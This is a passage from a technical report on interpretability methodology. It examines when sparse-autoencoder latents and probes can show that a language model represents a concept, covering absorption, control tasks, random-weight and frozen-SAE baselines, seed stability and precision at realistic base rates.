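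*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) studied pruned models, which have had some of their weights removed to reduce the compute needed to run them. An SAE trained on the original model can fail on the pruned one even when standard benchmarks show no sign of a problem. The middle layers, where most people probe, were the most sensitive. The paper also notes that an overall score of 0.99 is compatible with 5% of latents behaving incorrectly. It is therefore worth checking that the SAE was trained on the exact version of the model under test.

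### What the reconstruction error contains

A concept missing from the latents might still be found in the SAE's reconstruction error, because the error isn't just random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that it has a lot of structure. They ran public SAEs on about 247,000 activations from two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, and used linear regression to predict the error from the activation. Depending on the SAE, the regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vector. Part of the error might come from shrinkage, since SAEs tend to make reconstructions too small, by about 10% for Gemma Scope. But the predicted error pointed in a clearly different direction from the activation, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation.

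Engels and colleagues then compared the part of the error that the regression could predict (the linear error) with the remainder. In the middle layers, wider SAEs with the same L0 had less linear error, but the remainder stayed about the same size. They infer that the linear error includes concepts the SAE has not yet learned a latent for. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of the variation unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on the remainder, and its latents were about five percentage points more interpretable. These differences are small, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

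If they are right, a wider SAE may find a latent for a concept in the linear error, but is unlikely to help with the rest of the error. Improving the encoding, by computing a new code for each activation with the same dictionary, reduced the total unexplained variation by 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. This agrees with Barin-Pacela and colleagues' finding that the dictionary is a bigger problem than the encoder.

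Papers often call what an SAE leaves unexplained "dark matter", but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that they use the term for several quantities. Some use it for the share of variation that the SAE fails to rebuild, and others for the share of influence on the model's output that passes through the SAE's error. Both figures cover everything the SAE missed, so neither can replace a probe for the specific concept.

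### Rare concepts

An SAE gains little from a latent for a concept that almost never occurs. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built each activation, a vector of 100 numbers, from an average of 20 out of 3,200 known directions. The most common directions occurred in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. The researchers then trained four SAE designs with an L0 of 20 and 3,200 latents, enough for one per direction.

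The TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka sparse autoencoders all explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. But TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the directions they found were among the most common.

An SAE can reconstruct so much with so few correct directions because some directions occur far more often than others. In this set-up, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE that ignores the rare ones therefore loses little reconstruction accuracy, even though a researcher may care most about a rare concept, such as a request for help with a weapon.

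Rarity only partly explains the poor recovery. When Korznikov and colleagues made every direction equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200. The test is also very demanding. Under Garg and colleagues' formula, storing 3,200 concepts with 20 present at once takes about 20 × ln(3,200/20) ≈ 100 dimensions, leaving out an unknown constant, and the test provides 100. The result shows that an autoencoder can have high explained variance and still miss most of the concepts, though the percentages may not carry over to real models, which have thousands of dimensions.

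A latent probe can also do badly on a rare concept because its dataset contains too few positive examples. Collecting more positives fixes that problem, but it doesn't help if the autoencoder has no latent for the concept. If a probe on the raw activations succeeds with the same positives, a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the main problem.

### Splitting and absorption

Common concepts can lack a reliable latent too. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the first letter of a word, a concept whose labels are beyond dispute. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation at the word, and looked for corresponding latents in Gemma Scope. None of the SAEs performed as well as the linear probes.

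One latent at layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on several S-words in a test prompt but not on "short", where a latent that responds to variants of "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's dictionary direction pointed about a fifth as much towards "starts with S" as the general latent's did. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

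To check that this affected the model's output, Chanin and colleagues removed latents one at a time and measured how strongly the output favored the correct letter. For "short", removing the word's own latent had by far the largest effect. After they took the S component out of that latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model represented that "short" starts with S, even though the latent that seemed to stand for this concept did not activate.

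This is absorption. Suppose a general latent fires on seven of ten equally common words that start with S, while the other three, "short", "snake" and "silver", each have their own latent. None of the four latents fires on ten words that start with other letters. The general latent has an AUC of 0.5 + 0.7/2 = 0.85 and an F1 of 0.82. A probe on all four latents reaches an AUC of 1, but only for these words. If "storm" also has its own latent and appears only in the test set, the probe will miss it. A random split that puts "short" in both training and test would hide this failure, so the researcher should split the examples by word.

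The SAE's training objective rewards this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the activation for the word "short" is their sum. The SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

- Both latents fire with a value of 1, which adds 2λ to the loss.
- The "short" latent has the sum of the two directions as its dictionary direction and fires alone with a value of 1, which adds only λ. The encoder keeps the general latent silent by subtracting the "short" direction from its input weights, which gives 1 − 1 = 0.

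Both ways rebuild the activation exactly. If the same holds for "snake" and "silver", the average penalty over the ten words is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3λ without absorption and 1.0λ with it. Chanin and colleagues prove a general version of this. If *a* is the share of inputs with both the general and the specific concept, *g* is the share with the general concept alone, and δ is the degree of absorption from 0 to 1, the penalty is

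λ [ a(2 − δ) + g ]

It falls steadily as δ rises. The proof lets dictionary directions have any length. If they must all have length 1, the "short" latent has to fire with a value of √2 ≈ 1.41, and the average penalty with absorption is 1.12λ, still below 1.3λ. Designs such as TopK don't have this penalty, but they limit how many latents can fire, and absorption frees one of them to represent something else.

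Absorption can also be partial. In one of Chanin and colleagues' artificial experiments, the strength of the general concept varied slightly. Its latent had a value of 1.00 when the concept occurred alone and 0.22 when the specific concept was also present. When the general concept's strength dropped to 0.75, the latent did not fire. Weak activations may still rank above those on negative examples, so partial absorption can reduce accuracy at a fixed cut-off more than it reduces the AUC.

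Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They probably underestimate it, because they counted a case only if the general latent did not fire and one other latent clearly dominated. Later work still uses the first-letter task. *Tree SAE* (2026), for example, counts a latent as representing a letter if its F1 exceeds 0.4. A good absorption score therefore applies only to spelling, and an SAE that has one could still do badly on other concepts, such as spam.

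The researcher can adapt the absorption test to another concept by examining positive examples that the raw-activation probe classifies correctly but on which the best latent does not fire. If more specific latents fire on these examples, and their dictionary directions point partly along the raw probe's direction, absorption is a likely explanation.

In splitting, narrower latents replace the general one altogether. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. They report that Matryoshka SAEs have much less splitting and absorption than other designs but still have some. A narrower SAE for the same layer is also worth trying, because it has fewer latents available for special cases.

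### Latents for combinations

A latent may also represent two concepts at once. If red triangles are common, a single "red triangle" latent can fire in place of separate "red" and "triangle" latents. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations but only 20 separate concepts, so representing combinations takes many latents and is useful mainly in wide SAEs.

Suppose a wide SAE has a latent for each combination of color and shape, and the concept is "red". If the positives are spread evenly over ten shapes, each red latent fires on a tenth of them and on no negatives, for an AUC of 0.55, which is close to chance. All ten together reach an AUC of 1. A single-latent test would therefore suggest that the model doesn't represent red, whereas a probe with *k* = 10 would show that it does.

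*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four, on average, to rebuild each direction. Chanin and colleagues cite a case from related work in which a latent for Einstein broke down into parts including "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". But the second SAE also has a sparsity objective, so the parts it finds aren't necessarily the model's basic concepts either.

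### Concepts that form curves

So far this report has treated each concept as a single direction, but some concepts seem to need more than one. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the days of the week form a ring in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, while colours lie on a curved surface organised by hue and lightness. They call such shapes manifolds. Moving an activation along one of them, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly, so the model seems to use these shapes.

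An SAE could represent a ring with a small group of latents that all fire for every day and whose values together give the position. Or it could give each stretch of the ring its own latent, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. They tested five SAE designs at layer 19 and used only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variation. None of the designs represented the shapes with just a small group of latents. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a shape well beyond the number of dimensions it occupies, and the latents overlapped and partly duplicated one another. When the concept was years, most SAEs had some latents that fired every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

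If each latent covers one day, the best single latent for "mentions a day of the week" has an AUC of only 0.57 when positives are spread evenly across the days, while all seven latents together reach 1. In unusual cases, a few latents can also succeed where a linear probe on the raw activations fails, because the model stores the concept along a curve. Suppose the model stores the day only as a position on a flat ring. A straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days because they are neighbours, but no line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four. A non-linear probe can do it, and so can three latents that each respond to one day.

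Checking which latents tend to fire together, and which tend not to, helps identify those that belong to one curve. In Bhalla and colleagues' comparison on colours, days and temperature, this method grouped the latents correctly, but using the similarity between their dictionary directions did not. The comparison used only three latents for each shape.

Curvature alone does not explain why a concept would end up in the reconstruction error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a wider dictionary can approximate a curve more finely. So if a concept is curved, a probe should usually detect it from all the latents together but not from any single one.

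### Distortions that come from the SAE objective

Dorrell (2026) argues in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that splitting doesn't show that the model has only specific concepts and no general one, because the SAE's objective would produce splitting even if the model had a general concept. Dorrell derives conditions that every optimal code must satisfy under a loss that combines squared error with a sparsity penalty, without assuming anything about how the model stores concepts.

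One condition set by the SAE's training objective is that no latent fires only when another is firing, unless the two have the same direction. A "labrador" latent beside a complete "dog" latent would break this condition, because every labrador is a dog. The SAE can meet it by splitting "dog" into breeds, or by silencing the "dog" latent on labradors. The second is called absorption, and it in effect turns "dog" into "dog of some other breed". Either way, the general latent is missing because of the objective, even if the model itself has a clean direction for dogs.

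Using a wider SAE doesn't solve the problem of a missing latent. With enough latents, an optimal SAE could give every example its own latent. So when a "mathematics" latent splits into "geometry" and "topology" latents in a wider SAE, the split is due to the width and is not evidence that the model lacks a concept of mathematics.

Dorrell also derives what an optimal SAE can leave in the error. A concept can remain there if it varies widely while each of the latents is inactive, but not if it occurs only when some existing latent fires. For example, if the dictionary has a "dog" latent, the SAE has to fold the labrador direction into it. A stronger sparsity penalty allows more to remain in the error, so when the diagnostic probes find a concept there, it is reasonable to try an SAE with a weaker penalty, and so a higher L0, next.

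The conditions held well on a real SAE. Among 3,700 latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, none of the about 14 million pairs broke the rule on English Wikipedia or on the kind of web text used in training. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, one latent that seemed to respond to French loan words in English text fired so widely on French Wikipedia that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. Counting such pairs on the probe's own examples needs no labels. Many violations suggest that the SAE is a poor fit for that kind of text, in which case a latent's failure to detect the concept is even weaker evidence about what the model represents.

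Dorrell's theory describes an ideal SAE that finds the best code for every activation, which real encoders often fail to do. It covers the basic penalty but not designs such as TopK. Its conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so an SAE that meets them may still have poor latents. The theory is most useful for ruling out inferences, because a result that the objective would produce in any model can't be evidence about this one.

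### Evidence that a concept is absent

A claim that the model does not represent the concept has to be tested with probes on the raw activations. These should include a linear probe, a non-linear probe and an attention probe that can read every token, because each can find what the others miss. All of them should fail at every layer, or at least at layers spread through the network, since a concept can be easy to find at one layer and hard to find at another, as event depth was for single latents in the neutrino study.

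The choice of tokens to probe also matters. Chanin and colleagues could not measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model had copied information about the first letter to the end of the prompt, and changing the activation at the word had little effect. If the model can answer questions about the concept correctly, the information must be somewhere, and failed probes mean the researcher has looked in the wrong place or for the wrong format.

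Sometimes concepts cancel out in the activation. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three concepts of strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, where the last two have opposite directions. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE's code is (0.5, 0.2, 0), so the third concept is missing from the code despite its strength of 0.8. No probe could recover it from this activation, because strengths of 0.2 and 0 for the last two concepts would produce the same activation. The third concept might be clearly detectable in texts where the second is absent, so the positive examples should cover varied contexts.

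A score near 0.5 means little if the test set is small. When a probe is only guessing, the standard error of its AUC is about

√[ (n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋) ]

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative test examples. With 20 of each it is 0.092, so a measured AUC of 0.52 is compatible with a true value of about 0.70. With 500 of each it is 0.018, and a true value much above 0.56 becomes unlikely. This covers only the test set. A probe may also fail because it had too few training examples, so the researcher should train on increasing numbers of them and check that the score stays flat.

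The researcher also needs a positive control, a concept that the same procedure is known to detect. Suppose the question is whether a model represents irony in product reviews. The control could be whether the review is favourable, using the same reviews, layers, tokens and number of examples. If the probes detect favourable reviews with an AUC of 0.95 and irony with 0.51, broken code or badly chosen tokens are unlikely to explain the failure to detect irony. A control as subtle and rare as irony would be better, since an experiment can detect an easy concept and still be too weak to detect a difficult one. The researcher can also add a known direction to the activations of the positive examples, starting very weakly, to find the smallest strength that the probe detects.

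A careful negative result can support the conclusion that probes of the kinds tested could not detect irony in this model's activations on these reviews, at these layers and tokens, although they could detect a comparable concept from the same number of examples. It doesn't refute claim 1 in its broadest form, which almost any property of a text satisfies.

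## What to conclude when a latent does detect the concept

Suppose the search finds a latent that detects the concept with an AUC of 0.95 on new examples. The obvious reading is that the model represents the concept and that this latent isolates it. Four other explanations would produce the same score, and each has its own control:

- **The probe learned the task itself.** With enough adjustable weights, a probe can memorise which words or senders go with which label. A control task measures how well it can do this.
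- **The label follows a surface cue**, such as length or punctuation. Hard negatives and examples from a new source expose the cue.
- **The latent is a lucky pick.** The remedy is an untouched test set, plus a permutation test that repeats the whole search.
- **The structure is in the text, not in anything the model learned.** The control is to run the same procedure on a copy of the model with random weights.

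### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so "dog" might count as a verb wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

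| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predict parts of speech about equally well. But the large network learns random tags nearly as well as real ones, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. Shrinking the network removed much of its ability to memorise and barely lowered its accuracy on parts of speech. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help.

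A probe on one latent fits only a weight and a constant, but searching the dictionary for the best latent is also a kind of learning. Suppose there are 20 equally common words, ten of which name animals. One latent fires on nine of the animal words and nothing else, and every other latent fires on a single word. The best latent for "names an animal" has an AUC of 0.5 + 0.9/2 = 0.95. If ten of the words are instead labeled "yes" at random, and five of those are animals, the best latent has an AUC of only 0.55. The selectivity, which is the difference between the two AUCs, is 0.40. A probe on ten latents could use one for each "yes" word and reach an AUC of 1 on both the random labels and the animal labels, so its selectivity would be zero.

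This control needs the same words in training and test, because a probe can't predict the random tag of a new word. If the researcher splits the data by word instead, memorising words doesn't help on the real task either, so the split serves much of the same purpose as the control without a second probe.

Whole texts seldom repeat, so for a concept like spam the random labels have to be assigned by something that does, such as the sender. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns them by position. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed, and early positions succeed more often. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, so a probe can do well only by identifying the position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same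 position, which leaves position as the only useful cue. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their scores.

Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe, so a high control score is not always due to the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that looked selective on other tests still got 74% on random tags, against 94% on real ones. The paper questions whether the probe alone produces the control score, because if it did, it should be able to learn the random tags from any representation. Hewitt and Liang's results support this objection. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags at ELMo's first layer and 65.2% at its second, probably because words are easier to identify at the first.

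High selectivity is weaker evidence that a representation encodes the property itself than *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes it to be, because a surface cue is also much easier to learn than random labels. For example, a probe for adverbs that only detected the ending "-ly" would be highly selective.

### The same procedure on a model with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked how much of an SAE's apparent success depends on the model having learned anything. (Transformers are the kind of network behind most current language models.) They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each model:

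- every weight replaced by random noise with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the model's input and output
- Pythia's own saved weights from before training

In another test, the trained model received a new random vector for each token, so a word no longer had a consistent input. Any attempt to interpret the model should then fail.

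A language model wrote a description of each of 100 latents per SAE, then used it to judge whether the latent fired on marked tokens in new texts. On the larger models, the trained and randomised versions had about the same AUCs for these judgements and broadly similar reconstruction, while the version with inconsistent inputs had AUCs near 0.5. On the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones.

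Heap and colleagues found that latents in trained and randomised models differed in how widely their activation spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it stayed low because most latents responded to one token or a handful. Such latents get good scores because they are easy to describe and their descriptions are easy to confirm.

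An untrained network may have interpretable latents because random weights can pass on structure that was already in the text. If a layer's input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but not the sparse code *z*. Random weights may also add to this structure. Heap and colleagues found that word vectors looked sparser after passing through a small random network, but they leave open which effect matters more.

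Earlier comparisons had found differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, which fits the lower scores of the small randomised Pythia models. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is unusual here, because rare words already mark rare ideas, whereas nothing on a chessboard directly marks a knight fork. Their criticism is of the average description score, and they don't claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues read the result in the same limited way.

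Heap and colleagues did not test probes, but Hewitt and Liang had included an untrained network run on ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe on this network labeled 96.3% of parts of speech correctly, against 96.6% for one on ELMo's second layer. On accuracy alone, training seems to have contributed almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, so the probe on the trained layer was less able to rely on word identity.

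The baseline for a single latent is the best latent of an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the model. That SAE might well have an equally good latent for the words "living room", but probably not for whether an answer is correct. When training a second SAE would take too much compute, a classifier on word counts is a rough substitute, since it measures how well the words alone predict the concept.

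A tie with the random copy wouldn't refute claims 1 to 3, since they concern only what one can read from the activations, not how it got there, and the random copy would satisfy them too. But a tie would remove the reason to describe the concept as something the model learned.

### Frozen autoencoders

The SAE itself could also be less informative than it looks. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on real models with one part held at random values:

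- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each dictionary direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The encoder learns freely.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change. Only the firing thresholds and the dictionary learn.

If the usual scores measured how well an SAE has learned the model's concepts, a fully trained SAE should score much higher than the frozen versions. In the main comparison, it scored only slightly higher, with 0.72 against 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.90 against 0.87 on interpretability. The sparse probing score is the accuracy of a single latent, averaged over SAEBench's tasks, and guessing would score 0.5. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a latent's description to predict when the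 latent fires.

The headline result uses the frozen version that scored best on each measure. The full results for one design, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B are less even. The "editing" score measures how well an attempt changes one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

| SAE | Variance explained | One latent | Five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
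| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but is poor at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder is the reverse.

Which part of the SAE is frozen matters because a probe reads the latents' values, which the encoder computes. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn when each latent should fire, so its good probing score doesn't show that random latents detect concepts. The decoder's directions weren't completely arbitrary either, since Korznikov and colleagues drew them to vary in the same way as real activations.

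The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. If a latent starts in a random direction *r* and a concept's direction *f* is at right angles to it, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given concept, but one at 0.6 could still be useful. Raising the required cosine with the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95 limits the cosine with such a concept to about 0.3, and the probing score fell only slightly, from 0.659 to 0.637.

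The frozen encoder is therefore the fairest control for a probe. In the table, its best latents beat guessing by 0.138, about 60% of the trained SAE's margin of 0.221, even though their firing patterns are random. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to the size of the dictionary, because almost any concept will line up with some of its 73,728 latents.

The trained SAE's lead on probing was still statistically significant in 21 of 30 comparisons, which covered two SAE designs, two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The wins were unevenly spread:

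| Compared with | Significant leads on probing |
|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 11 of 12 |
| Frozen decoder | 8 of 12 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 2 of 6 |

One of the eight wins over a frozen decoder came against an SAE that had failed to train and scored exactly 0.5. Each comparison also uses only three training runs per SAE, too few to treat a non-significant difference as a tie. Learned firing patterns beat random ones, but by less than one might hope. Interpretability shows a similar divide, with only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents having descriptions that scored above 0.7.

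These averages aren't enough to judge a single latent and concept. If the best trained latent detects French with an AUC of 0.97 and the best latent from a frozen encoder of the same width reaches 0.70, the SAE has found something that random directions miss. If the scores are 0.74 and 0.72, it hasn't. If both reach 0.97, the concept probably changes the activation so strongly that many random directions detect it. That is good evidence for claim 2, even though the trained latent does no better than the best one from the frozen encoder.

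Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the frozen versions on the same data and with the same settings as the SAE under test, repeating this with several random seeds, and interpreting each measure separately instead of giving an overall pass or fail. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one high-end GPU, so the control is practical at this scale.

### Whether the latent recurs in another training run

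Training an SAE from different random starting weights can produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on one component of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. About 30% of the latents recurred across seeds. Dictionaries also varied with the seed in three models and several SAE designs, though ReLU SAEs with the usual penalty were more stable than TopK ones, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

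Delisle and Tan count a latent as recurring if its dictionary direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in the other SAE. According to them, the latents that matter most to the model's predictions are unstable because of "massive activations", enormous values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens. These can put up to 99.9% of the variation in a middle layer along one direction.

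TopK has trouble with such a direction because many combinations of latents can reconstruct it equally well, and different training runs settle on different ones. For example, if the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (10, 0), one latent with direction (1, 0) can reconstruct the activation with a value of 10. Two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) can also reconstruct it, each with a value of 6.25, because their second coordinates cancel. Deleting the first of these two leaves (5, −3.75), and the large error in the second coordinate makes the deleted latent look very important to the model.

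TopK does not favor either solution. A penalty on the size of the values favors the single latent, for which it is 10, over the pair, for which it is 12.5. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred rose from 6% to 95%. Removing the dominant direction before training and restoring it afterwards also raised the share, from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Across the whole dictionary, however, only 44–68% of latents recurred even then, so most of the ordinary instability has some other cause.

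Probes seem to escape the worst of this problem. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on four text datasets in eight models, with these average accuracies:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Full activation | 79–86% |
| 20 latents chosen using the labels | 74–81% |
| 20 random latents | 46–48% |
| Dominant direction alone | 38–40% |

A probe on the dominant direction does barely better than guessing on this mix of two-way and many-way tasks, and removing the direction from the full activation changes accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Training the SAEs without it changes the probing accuracy of their latents by no more than one point. So a direction can hold nearly all of the variation but contain almost no information about these labels. The random latents are a useful baseline because they show how much of the score comes from choosing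 latents rather than from having 20 of them.

The dominant direction does distort one figure that people often report next to a probe. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variation, yet missed 33% of what lay outside that direction, where the concepts are more likely to be. If the dominant direction holds a share *w* of the variation and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the rest is about

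(unexplained share of the total) / (1 − w)

With *w* at 99%, an SAE that misses 0.2% overall misses about 20% of everything else.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) introduces ConSDL, a method intended to make the whole dictionary more consistent. ConSDL replaces the encoder with sparse coding, which computes a new code for every activation, and uses it throughout training. Earlier attempts at this produced poor dictionaries once there were thousands of concepts. After finding which latents should be active, ConSDL adds a step that recalculates their values without the sparsity penalty, which otherwise makes them too small. It also adds a penalty for latents that fire together and have very similar directions, to keep the dictionary from filling up with duplicates.

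Choi and colleagues matched the latents from different runs. The matched dictionary directions had an average cosine of 0.84, and the latents' values had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six SAE designs, but 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best design on each measure.

ConSDL's extra consistency came with little loss in sparse probing performance. On the 113 text tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, single ConSDL latents had an average AUC of 0.73 on Pythia-160M, equal to the best SAEs, and 0.74 on GPT-2 Small, where the best SAEs reached 0.75. With five latents, ConSDL's AUC was 0.01 to 0.02 lower than the best SAEs'. ConSDL is slower to train, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models.

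Recurrence across training runs is a good filter for flukes. Latents from two frozen encoders with different random weights, for example, would almost never match. But as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, recurrence doesn't validate a latent's meaning. According to Dorrell's theory, the training objective itself favours some distortions. Every run has the same objective, so a latent for "dog, except labradors" could appear in all of them.

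A researcher with a second SAE can check whether it contains a latent with nearly the same direction as the original, and whether a fresh search finds any latent that detects the concept equally well. If no latent has nearly the same direction but the search finds one that detects the concept equally well, the result still supports claim 3, because a single latent isolates the concept in each SAE, though the original latent is not special. If the search fails, the original result depends on one training run.

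### Precision and recall of one latent

An AUC of 0.95 measures how well a latent ranks examples. People often make the stronger claim that the concept is present whenever the latent fires. This claim depends on precision, the share of the texts the latent fires on that contain the concept.

Suppose a latent fires on 90 of 100 positive examples and 5 of 100 negative ones. Its recall is 0.90 and its precision is 90/95, or about 0.95. The precision holds only for a test set that is half positive. If *r* is the recall, *f* the share of negatives on which the latent fires, and *π* the share of all texts that have the concept, then

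precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

In a collection where one text in a thousand has the concept, this latent's precision is 0.018. Only about one in 56 of the texts it fires on would have the concept, even though its recall and AUC are unchanged.

Counting only strong activations as firing usually raises precision. Suppose a higher threshold lowers the recall to 0.60 and removes all five false alarms. If one text in a thousand is positive, a precision of 0.9 still requires a false-alarm rate below about 0.00007. When a latent never fires on *n* negatives, we can be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*, so the test would need about 45,000 negatives rather than 100.

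Precision is often easier to estimate directly, by hand-labelling a random sample of the texts in a large general corpus on which the latent fires. The sample should include weak activations unless the claim excludes them. The strongest activations, which most websites show first, tend to make a latent look more precise than it is.

Low recall with high precision suggests that the latent represents a narrower concept or has lost some cases to absorption. When it fires, the concept being tested is probably present, but the concept may also be present when it doesn't fire. High recall with low precision suggests that the latent represents a broader concept or a surface cue that usually accompanies the concept being tested.

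### A checklist for reporting a latent

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence that a latent predicts a concept. They count a correlation on the training data as weak evidence, and good performance on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline, as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence also requires tests on new kinds of input, baselines with access to the same labels, and checks for confounds and for leaks between training and test data.

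The checklist below combines these standards with this section's controls, using invented results for a spam latent. The spam latent clearly beats the untrained copy and the frozen encoder, and a new search in a second SAE finds one nearly as good. However, the original spam latent does worse on hard negatives, and if one message in ten were spam, about a third of the messages it flagged would not be spam.

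| Control | What to report | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched test set | AUC, its error range and the number of latents searched | 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93), 16,384 latents |
| Raw-activation probe | AUC with the same training examples | 0.96 |
| Permutation test | p-value when every shuffle repeats the search | 0.001 |
| Control task | Best latent's AUC when each sender has a random label | 0.57 |
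| Surface cues | AUC on hard negatives, and AUC of message length alone | 0.84 and 0.62 |
| New kind of input | AUC on text messages | 0.83 |
| Untrained copy of the model | AUC of the best latent in an SAE trained on it | 0.76 |
| Frozen encoder | AUC of the best latent at the same width | 0.73 |
| Second training run | Cosine of the closest latent, and AUC of the best latent in a new search | 0.81 and 0.90 |
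| Firing | Recall, false-alarm rate and threshold, with precision at a realistic share of spam | 0.70, 0.04 and 1.5 (weaker activations don't count as firing), with precision 0.66 at 10% spam |

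## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

The controls in that checklist test only what a researcher can read from the activations, not whether the model's computation uses the concept (claim 4). A latent could therefore pass every control and still have no influence on the output.

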